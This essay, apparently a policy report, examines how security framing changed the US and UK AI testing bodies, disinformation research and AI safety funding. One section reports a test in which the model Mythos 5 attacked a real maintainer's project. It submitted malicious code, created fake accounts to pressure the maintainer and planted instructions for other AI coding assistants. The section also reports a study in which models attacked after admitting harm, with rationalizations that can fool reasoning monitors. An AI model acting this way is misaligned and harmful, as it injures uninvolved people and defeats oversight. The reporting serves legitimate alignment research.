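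Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or alter the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president would give the center more prominence "and perhaps more funding". The hope for prominence has some merit. The center had only a marginal part in the decisions to block Mythos and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to it, but decision-makers may listen to people who work near them.

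The hope for more funding is harder to support, since Congress decides the center's appropriation and the White House can only request it. If the optimists are right, the administration's next budget request should include a large increase for the center. Publication may even become less likely, because Cairncross, who would supervise the transferred officials, helped to stop it.

Without the alarm over Mythos, the same administration would almost certainly still have dropped discrimination and watermarks as subjects, because it did so in 2025, before Mythos existed. The center's budget would probably be about as low, and most of the trouble over directors would still have happened. The center might have fewer companies' models to test, but it would probably still be publishing reports on Chinese ones. On this comparison, the security turn gave the center more access to models and made it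 less open.

### New tests and a bill in Congress

Some of the center's work still reaches the public. On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected its 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry tests relied on openly harmful requests, while DualChem's questions are realistic but ambiguous, such as how to synthesize a protein, where the same procedure could produce something useful or dangerous. The benchmark is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice.

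Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the danger was high and the benefit low. They often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Developers can use that finding to improve any model's refusals, so a test built for national security also has civilian value.

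For DualChem, Scale released its results and described its method but withheld the questions so that future models can't learn the answers. The center could report its own evaluations in the same way. But the partnership also shows how security concerns narrow the choice of subject. Scale asked the government which area of national security to begin with, so harms to ordinary users were never an option, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's policy chief said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the obstacle to a public test for deception or discrimination is a lack of official demand rather than of methods.

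NIST has also announced a more general testing program, the AI Technology Evaluation. It will supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). How useful the program is for safety will depend on which areas NIST selects.

The most promising development for the center is a bill that would establish it in law. The House science committee voted unanimously for the bill on June 25, 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "standards" with "security". It authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, a third more than this year's $15 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

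Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

Concern about security helped the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that awareness of cyber risks and the chaotic response to Mythos had raised interest in the center, and that a frightening incident could suddenly increase support. Emergency funding for public health has come and gone in a similar way. A legal basis would give the center some protection when concern fades, because a future commerce secretary could not abolish it just by announcing it.

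The same committee also approved bills that would restore parts of the 2023 plan. One would direct NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content, and another would direct it to develop voluntary ways of documenting AI models. A third, which passed 29–0, would put into law a program that gives academic researchers access to computing power and data, so that advanced research doesn't happen only inside large companies. None of the bills that Roll Call lists deals with algorithmic discrimination. A Congress preoccupied with security has still given bipartisan support to content labels and computing for universities, so discrimination was probably left out more because of party politics than because of security.

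Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. Two people familiar with the committee's discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, and its laboratories already do a good deal of open science. The center might get far more money and computing power in the War Department, but it would no longer be a civilian body.

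## The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute has roughly eight times the American center's budget. It also still publishes its research, while officials in Washington have stopped the center's public reports on AI models. This makes the effects of a turn to security easier to trace in Britain, where anyone can compare what the institute published before and after it dropped bias as a focus in February 2025.

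### The 2023 mandate and the new name

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the original mandate in November 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four priorities for the first evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or large-scale disinformation.
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
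- The safety and security of AI systems, especially how easily users can defeat their safeguards.
- Loss of control, including models' ability to deceive people or copy themselves.

The paper defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, but when Peter Kyle renamed the institute, he used "security" to cover threats to the public as well. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". His department went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

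That is wrong about the institute's mandate, which names biased outputs and discrimination under one of its four priorities. It is closer to the truth about the institute's actual work. The first technical results, in May 2024, covered leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the strength of their safeguards, but not societal impacts.

Kyle's statement and his letter to the Commons science committee also allowed for a wider range of work than the headlines suggested. Neither rules out work on misinformation, which Rishi Sunak had mentioned alongside bias in 2023. In both, Kyle repeats a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, which is a reason to study alignment.

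Critics focused on what the government had removed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly dropped the agency's focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms. In a longer statement quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he said inequality, jobs and the environment also needed study. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" and warned that it could leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

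AI Now (2025), an American research institute, objected to the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now saw as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of advanced AI. Kyle said the partnership was meant to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities. The AI Security Institute's original mandate already included drawing on defense and national security experts, so this part of the change was a matter of degree.

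### Money and staff

The government has announced the institute's funding in large sums covering several years, and the institute has reported its staff only in round numbers.

| Date | Funding announced | Researchers or technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, then level annual funding to 2030 | The taskforce's research team |
| February 2024 | – | About 24 |
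| May 2024 | – | More than 30 |
| June 2025 | £240 million | – |
| March 2026 | – | More than 100 |
| October 2026 | – | More than 100 |

The February 2024 figure comes from AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) (the institute kept its initials when it was renamed), and the March 2026 figure comes from DSIT's annual report. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million was part of the government's 2025 Spending Review. That would come to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. The Associated Press's comparison with the American center implies about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million, which fits the four-year period.

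It is hard to say how much of this funding the institute owes to its new name. Labour was free to spend less after winning the 2024 election, so even funding at the 2024–25 level could count as a gain, although Sunak's government had promised to continue that level every year until 2030 if the institute still needed the money. The new name probably made the budget easier for a minister to defend four months later, but growing concern about what AI models could do might have been enough to secure the money.

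The institute's technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and March 2026, so the new criminal misuse team probably did not have to take researchers from other teams. The team works with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In July 2025, five months after Kyle announced the team, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025).

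### Ninety-seven posts

The institute's blog is the best public record of the subjects it chooses. AISI posted 97 items between February 5, 2024 and October 26, 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after it. The table below counts each post once, under the main subject of its title and one-line summary. Rates are annual because the two periods differ in length, at about 12 and 20 months.

| Subject | Posts before | Posts after | Per year before | Per year after |
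|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and human oversight of AI | 1 | 18 | 1 | 11 |
| Misuse and security | 2 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Effects on users and society | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Evaluation methods, tools and general model tests | 12 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Partnerships, plans and other news | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Some of the sorting is debatable. The institute files its study of AI-assisted fraud under "Societal Resilience", but the table counts it as misuse. Posts on whether AI agents can escape from a sealed test environment count as alignment and control, though they also concern security. General tests of new models in 2024 included checks for dangerous knowledge, so the table understates the early work on misuse. A post can also announce anything from a major experiment to a small software tool. These problems affect the exact numbers more than the direction of the trend. If half the later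 posts on alignment belonged elsewhere, their annual rate would still have risen about fivefold.

Excluding news posts, 12% of posts before the change and 13% after it were about effects on users and society. None of the 97 titles or summaries in either period mentions bias or discrimination.

The dates also help to separate the effect of the new name from the effect of events. The nine later misuse posts that are mainly about hacking all appeared in March 2026 or later, more than a year after the renaming. By then, models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks on simulated networks, which the institute would probably have studied under either name. Alignment and control work began to appear sooner, with a paper on controlling AI agents in April 2025, but that was only two months after the renaming, so the research must have started before it.

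### Evaluation

By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, but its blog had named only five of them in titles or summaries. That count understates what it published, because the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combined results from two years of tests, but outsiders still cannot see most of the results model by model. This was partly true under the old name as well, since the 2023 mandate allowed the institute to withhold findings that it could not share safely. But the promise to share narrowed from making its work "available to the world" in 2023 to sharing research with "our allies" in Kyle's statement.

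The institute shares its tools more openly than its results. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running tests on language models, and it has since added free tools for isolating AI agents, reading records of their behavior and deciding how many tests to run. A university group can use them to test a model for discrimination as easily as for hacking ability. AI evaluation seems to have benefited from the institute's growth, even where the institute's own tests concentrate on national security.

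In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, worried that such a reorganization takes twelve months, or three generations of frontier models. The institute also lost its full-time chief technology officer in September, when Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). People in Washington feared that moving the center's officials to the White House would affect what it reported. The British move has had no obvious effect of that kind. The institute published six blog posts in October 2026, including a detailed account of an accident in its own tests.

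### The Alignment Project

In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, its fund for outside research on alignment. New partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million. If all of it went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

The institute's other grant programs were much smaller. In October 2024 it had invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" AI safety, meaning the effects of AI on society and infrastructure. The scheme began with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The institute named twenty winners in April 2025, two months after the renaming, and they would have used up the first £4 million if each received the maximum grant. A £5 million Challenge Fund then offered grants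 of up to the same amount for research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports. This fund may have replaced the systemic scheme's second stage, though the similar sums are only weak evidence of that.

How much of the £27 million is new money for alignment research depends on the partners. A charity or company that was already planning to fund such research would have spent the money on it anyway. The government's own contribution is more likely to be new, and ministers have continued to stress alignment. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was supporting alignment "in particular".

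### The July 2026 incident

An accident that summer showed why an institute devoted to security needs alignment researchers. In a test, the institute had asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was normal for these tests, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

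In its written reasoning during the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), six of the institute's researchers tested whether this was a reasonable mistake. On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

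After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the rules and would harm a real person. But when it went back to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, refrained, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it recognized an alignment test. The result also depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

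Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models produced for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. These arguments can defeat a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because they make an attack look like part of the exercise. A developer who tested a model only by asking it which actions were acceptable would also miss the problem.

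This is open alignment research, and developers and academics can use the findings. The institute published the method and named the models, including the ones that did badly. Anthropic issued its own analysis the same day, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is getting access to the records for an independent review. Only a few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, but the attack had targeted strangers, so there was a reason beyond national security to restrict access.

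In this study and a few other posts in the alignment row, the institute was investigating a problem that its own security testing had caused, but most of the 18 posts have nothing to do with the incident. The security label did not prevent the growth in alignment research, though it probably did not cause it either. That growth partly reflects the institute's larger staff and the worrying behavior of newer models. In this field, the British case looks like crowding in, or at least like civilian research expanding alongside a security program.

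### Social harms after the change

The institute kept more of its societal work than ministers' descriptions suggest. After the renaming, AISI listed six areas of risk, and two of them, "societal resilience" and "human influence", covered much of that work. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's answer in the House of Lords, gave examples of the institute's priorities in October 2025 but mentioned neither area.

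| Societal impact named in 2023 | Example on the blog after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | Large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025 |
| Effects on democracy | A study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, September 2025 |
| Psychological impacts | A paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, April 2026 |
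| Privacy harms | An international exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, among other risks, July 2025 |
| Biased outputs | None |
| Systemic discrimination | None |

The voter study appeared seven months after the renaming and dealt directly with misinformation. The institute also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity, which relates to Birtwistle's concern about jobs. AISI's societal resilience team cites chatbots that have drawn young people toward self-harm as one reason it exists.

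This pattern suggests that security was not the only reason for dropping bias. A study of chatbots and voters is no more closely connected to weapons or crime than a study of discrimination. Kyle's statement paired bias with freedom of speech and said the team's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Ministers may have wanted to keep a government laboratory out of an argument over censorship, particularly in a week when Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI agreement in Paris.

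The loss is also hard to measure because the institute had published so little on bias. In its first 15 months, none of its blog posts was mainly about the subject. The institute mostly dropped a promise to work on bias, which might have mattered more later, when it had over 100 technical staff and could have assigned a team to it.

There is no sign that the programs Kyle had named for work on bias grew to replace the work expected of the institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge already existed, and AI assurance (methods of checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to use) covers many problems besides discrimination. His department also mentioned support for regulators but gave no funding figure.

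Under its 2023 mandate, the AI Security Institute was to build on outside research on societal impacts, including work by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. But in July 2025 the technology secretary asked the Turing Institute, too, to shift its focus to national security, defense and "sovereign capability". Lloyd (2025) confirmed this in *Alan Turing Institute*, in answer to a question about whether a new cyber-defense program would affect funding for the institute's other AI research.

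DSIT, the department that was supposed to look after bias, closed in July 2026. When it closed, a minister told the House of Lords where the AI Security Institute, the national research funding agency, the Government Digital Service and the Sovereign AI Unit would go. Computer Weekly's account of her answers does not mention where the Fairness Innovation Challenge or the work on AI assurance would go.

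## Research on bias, misinformation and online safety

In Britain, dropping bias as a research topic mostly prevented work that nobody had started. The American losses are more concrete. Since 2024, Stanford University has wound down much of a leading laboratory, the government has canceled research grants partway through, and federal agencies have closed or shrunk four units that tracked foreign propaganda. Security agencies took a larger part in AI policy over the same period, but the timing of these cuts and the official reasons for them suggest that this was seldom the cause.

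### What ended, and when

| Date | What ended or shrank | Known size | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Stanford Internet Observatory's election research | Eight staff in the whole laboratory | Founding grants running out |
| February 2025 | FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | – | "More pressing priorities" and "weaponization" |
| February 2025 | Work on foreign influence at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | At least a dozen staff | Straying from its mission |
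| April 2025 | State Department office on foreign disinformation | 40 staff and about 80 contractors | Censorship |
| From April 2025 | National Science Foundation (NSF) grants on many subjects | About 430 grants, $328 million | Free speech and efficient spending |
| August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | $7 million a year | Redundancy and censorship |

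The NSF cancellations involved the most money, but only part of it was for safety research. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that many of the grants aimed to improve science education for minority and underserved students. According to Threatbeat's summary of that reporting, published under the same title, nearly two dozen projects dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems, or a scholarship program for cybersecurity students. If those grants were of average size, they were worth about $18 million, less than 6% of the total. Misinformation research may have lost more than its share of that $18 million, because the NSF also canceled AI projects, including work on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

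Some grants seem to have ended because of a word in their description. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants and lost the one she had thought was "totally safe", which funded research on helping people understand AI. She suspected that it was ended because its abstract contained the word "misinformation", according to Zimmer and Miller (2025). NSF (2025) denies that it keeps a list of words to avoid and says it will not hear appeals.

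The policy is less clear about bias, so applicants have to guess how officials will apply it. The NSF objects to projects that benefit only people with a particular protected characteristic, such as race or sex, but it still allows studies of such characteristics when the research question requires them. A test of whether a medical AI system makes more mistakes with women might qualify, while a project to help women enter AI research probably would not.

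The cuts to federal units have lasted. In 2024, CISA ran an election-day war room to share information with state and local officials. The agency would be largely absent from the November 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the administration's proposed 2027 budget could require another 900 layoffs at CISA. AI has given foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

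### What the courts restored

Six University of California researchers sued in June 2025 over grants canceled by the NSF and two other agencies. A federal judge in California ordered the agencies to reinstate the grants while the case continued, and by the end of that month the NSF was restoring 114 awards.

On appeal, only some of the researchers kept that protection. The Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) held that agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by canceling grants under President Trump's executive orders against diversity programs, because the agencies were trying to suppress viewpoints they disagreed with. Agencies had canceled other grants with a form letter that gave no specific explanation. The court treated those cancellations as essentially a contract dispute, which the judge probably had no power to hear. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined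 to take the case, as CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reports.

Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, estimates that about $324 million is at stake, while LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) puts the figure at roughly $1 billion. The researchers later added more agencies to the suit, which may explain the gap.

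The decision helps research on discrimination more than research on misinformation. A misinformation grant canceled by form letter, with no connection to the diversity orders, would fall into the group that lost. Its holder could try the same free speech argument, but the NSF would answer that it was refusing to fund censorship. The order also covers only University of California researchers, so it doesn't help Fiesler. A Massachusetts judge's ruling in July 2026 could help more researchers. The judge held that the administration could not use a policy change to rewrite the terms of grants it had already awarded, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

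Congress helped cause the losses. In December 2024 it failed to extend funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. The department moved the work to a new office, which it closed four months later. The House science committee's 2026 bill on tracing the origin of digital content would support some related research but would not restore any of these offices.

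### Security, cost or politics

The FBI provides the best evidence that security priorities displaced this work. In a February 5, 2025 memo reprinted by FARA.us, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the bureau's Foreign Influence Task Force, partly "to free resources to address more pressing priorities". She also gave a political reason, the risk of "further weaponization". Other memos from the same day moved Justice Department resources toward drug cartels and organized crime, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. One security task may therefore have displaced another, but neither had much to do with AI.

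Security is a poor explanation for the other losses. If AI security programs had taken the money, agencies without them should have kept their research on misinformation. The State Department and the NSF lost that work within days of each other, and neither gave AI security as a reason. Stanford's laboratory began winding down eight months before Britain renamed its AI institute, and almost two years before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington. The NSF's canceled projects even included work on cybersecurity.

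Cost cutting explains more of the cancellations. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump created to reduce federal spending, arrived at the NSF on April 14, 2025, four days before the agency announced its new priorities. The NSF also said it had to spend taxpayers' money as efficiently as possible. But it chose which projects to cancel by subject, while an agency that only wanted to save money could have canceled its least promising or most expensive ones.

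The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected its August 2025 cuts to save more than $700 million a year, of which only $7 million would come from the Foreign Malign Influence Center. It expected to save more from its centers for biosecurity ($29 million) and cyber threats ($10 million), which a security agenda would normally protect. A general wish to shrink the office therefore explains some of the cuts. But the influence center was the only one that the office alleged officials had used to censor political opponents. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disputed the official claim that other agencies already did the influence center's job, according to Newsday.

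Political opposition is consistent with both the choice of subjects and the reasons officials gave. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused his department's office of working to "silence and censor" Americans, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley called the FBI task force "highly politicized", and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that CISA had strayed "far off mission", according to Newsday. The NSF said it would not fund efforts against misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech. These agencies have separate budgets, yet they gave nearly the same reason within about three months.

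### A defense against Russia

Much of the field had itself grown under a security label. *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling* (DiResta and Jurecic, 2025) traces its expansion to the discovery that Russian military intelligence and a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts had interfered in the 2016 election. In 2016, Congress directed the Global Engagement Center, which began by countering terrorist messages online, to expose propaganda from foreign governments. During Donald Trump's first term, the FBI created its task force in 2017, CISA opened in 2018, and Congress established the Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2019.

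Civilian research also grew, and treating the problem as national security seems to have helped it grow. Social media companies hired investigators, some of them from the FBI and intelligence agencies, and published data on fake accounts they had linked to governments. University groups used the data to write public reports. One report, by Stanford researchers and the analysis firm Graphika, exposed a Pentagon influence operation, which suggests that the security focus had not made the researchers dependent on the government. Some of this research would have happened anyway, since social media was already a large subject, but without the Russian operation the companies would have had much less reason to hire investigators or share data.

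The national security label became a problem when the false claims came from Americans. In 2020, Stanford, the University of Washington, Graphika and the Atlantic Council formed the Election Integrity Partnership to track rumors about voting. Foreign governments ran influence operations that year, but the most viral claims of fraud came from domestic influencers and Trump. The partnership sometimes told social media companies about posts that seemed to break their rules. According to The Free Press, a House Judiciary Committee report later alleged that the partnership's cooperation with the Department of Homeland Security had let the government "launder its censorship activities". Critics could cite real contacts with a security agency, and the former intelligence staff at the companies, as signs of a government plot.

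The critics had some reasonable concerns. Renée DiResta, the Stanford laboratory's former research director, and Quinta Jurecic accept that government contact with social media companies raises legitimate questions, that officials sometimes misidentified posts as foreign, and that people sometimes exaggerated the threat. But the main legal accusation failed. In *Hines v. Stamos*, two conservative activists claimed that the partnership and a related project on vaccine rumors had censored them. Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, because the plaintiffs lacked standing and his court lacked jurisdiction, according to DiResta's *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). One plaintiff's pages had appeared in a single file, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. DiResta was a defendant, so her account is partisan, but Doughty was no ally of hers. In a 2023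 case, he restricted contact between federal officials and social media companies and wrote that the allegations, if true, might describe the worst attack on free speech in American history.

DiResta also says that companies took no action on about two-thirds of the content the partnership reported to them. When they did act, they usually added a label and left the post up.

The dismissal came two years too late for the Stanford Internet Observatory. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that the laboratory had faced three lawsuits, which cost the university millions of dollars. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the laboratory, and the laboratory blamed the end of its founding grants rather than outside pressure. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) recounts that Jim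 Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, took credit anyway. Both explanations may be right, since few donors want to fund a laboratory that might spend the next three years in court. Political pressure evidently did not end this work everywhere, since the University of Washington faced similar attacks but its center still had about 20 researchers on the subject, according to GeekWire.

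The security label gave the field's opponents material for their argument, but their opposition to the subject matter was probably the deeper reason the field became a target. Research on discrimination suffered too, although nobody had presented it as defense against Russia. The label also failed to protect the work it described most accurately. Tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda is national security work by any ordinary definition, and the administration closed the offices that did it. Civilian researchers who rename their projects to survive, as Leicht suspected some AI safety advocates were doing, can't count on the new name to protect them if a later government dislikes the subject.

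### Trust and safety teams at companies

Social media companies have also reduced their trust and safety work, which deals with abuse, fraud and deception on their services. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and soon dismissed most of its staff. In January 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that the number of trust and safety engineers at the company had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55. Musk said the whole workforce had shrunk by about the same proportion, from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. General cost cutting could therefore explain the loss of engineers, although Musk was also hostile to much of their work.

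Meta's best-known change looks more political. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, the company announced it would end its American fact-checking program and let users write notes on misleading posts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that he wanted to restore free expression. Neither company said it needed the staff or money for national security.

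DiResta and Jurecic write that lawsuits over alleged censorship led the government to stop warning social media companies even about hostile foreign accounts. This left the companies' remaining investigators with less information, regardless of their budgets.

### What survives as crime prevention

Work on online harms has done better when the harm is a crime that almost nobody defends. Stanford ended its election research but kept its work on child safety, as well as the laboratory's journal and annual conference. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias and set up a team to work on fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published shortly after the institute changed its name, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne said efforts to stop AI from generating such images appeared to be continuing.

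American law shows the same preference. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A month earlier, the NSF had canceled research on detecting deepfakes. The same technique can be used to fake a politician's speech or to put a schoolgirl's face in a pornographic video, but only research on the political use is likely to start an argument about political speech.

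| Harm | Identifiable offender? | Part of a dispute over political speech? | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images of child sexual abuse | Yes | No | Kept in Britain |
| Fraud | Yes | No | Gained a dedicated team in Britain |
| Foreign propaganda | Yes | Yes | US offices closed or shrunk |
| Domestic election rumors | Sometimes | Yes | Ended at Stanford, continued at Washington |
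| Discrimination by AI systems | Usually not | Yes | Dropped by the British and American testing bodies |
| Chatbots that persuade or flatter users | Usually not | Less often | Continued at the British institute |

The first two rows and the fifth fit the expectation that a security mandate would keep work on harms that have an offender and drop the rest. Foreign propaganda and chatbots do not fit it, and the dispute over speech predicts those results better. The comparison covers only a few institutions in two countries, and a government with other political priorities might choose differently. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue too. If that happened, even alignment research could lose support, however useful security agencies found it.

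### Support from online safety laws

Some of this work now has a legal basis that doesn't depend on a security budget. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social media and search companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from some legal content. These duties took effect in 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that breach them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

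The Act mostly covers harms that a security mandate would still have covered. Its list of priority offenses includes child sexual abuse, fraud and foreign interference. An earlier version of the bill would have required the largest services to address some content that was legal but harmful to adults. Ministers removed this requirement in 2022 after critics objected that it threatened free speech. Ordinary false rumors are usually legal, so companies have few duties to deal with them when adults see them. The Act was also not written to test AI systems for discrimination.

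The European Union's Digital Services Act covers more of the missing subjects. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, public debate, children and fundamental rights such as protection from discrimination. Outside auditors check whether the companies comply, and approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

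These rules create jobs in compliance and auditing, and they give researchers information that X and other companies had been making harder to get. But they do not replace the NSF's grants. Companies write risk assessments to answer a regulator's questions, and they have an interest in giving reassuring answers. Academics still need funding to study the data, which the European rules do not provide to American universities.

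The United States has no comparable federal law, but states can sue companies under their consumer protection laws. In January 2026, for example, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, over alleged harm to children. A lawsuit like this can uncover internal documents and force a company to change its product, even if no one calls the problem a national security threat. But it usually begins after people have been hurt, whereas a research group can look for the same failure before a product is released.

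## Where AI safety researchers and their funding go

Most AI safety researchers work for nonprofits, universities and companies rather than for government institutes. A security program could crowd out civilian work by hiring these researchers or changing what their funders support, even if no civilian agency lost any funding. No public dataset follows researchers from job to job, so there is less evidence here than for the agencies.

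### Six hundred researchers or several thousand

The most detailed count is by McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, who estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author had counted 300 and 100. Sorting the technical organizations on McAleese's list by employer gives this division:

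| Employer | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, small companies and training programs | 332 | 55% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Defense and intelligence agencies | None listed | – |

McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made a guess for each organization, which he described as intuitive. The list covers groups that work on AI safety under that name. It leaves out researchers who divide their time between safety and other subjects, and nearly everyone who deals with fraud or abuse at online services. One reader commented that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another thought the whole count was probably 50 to 100% too low, because McAleese's revisions had always raised the earlier figures.

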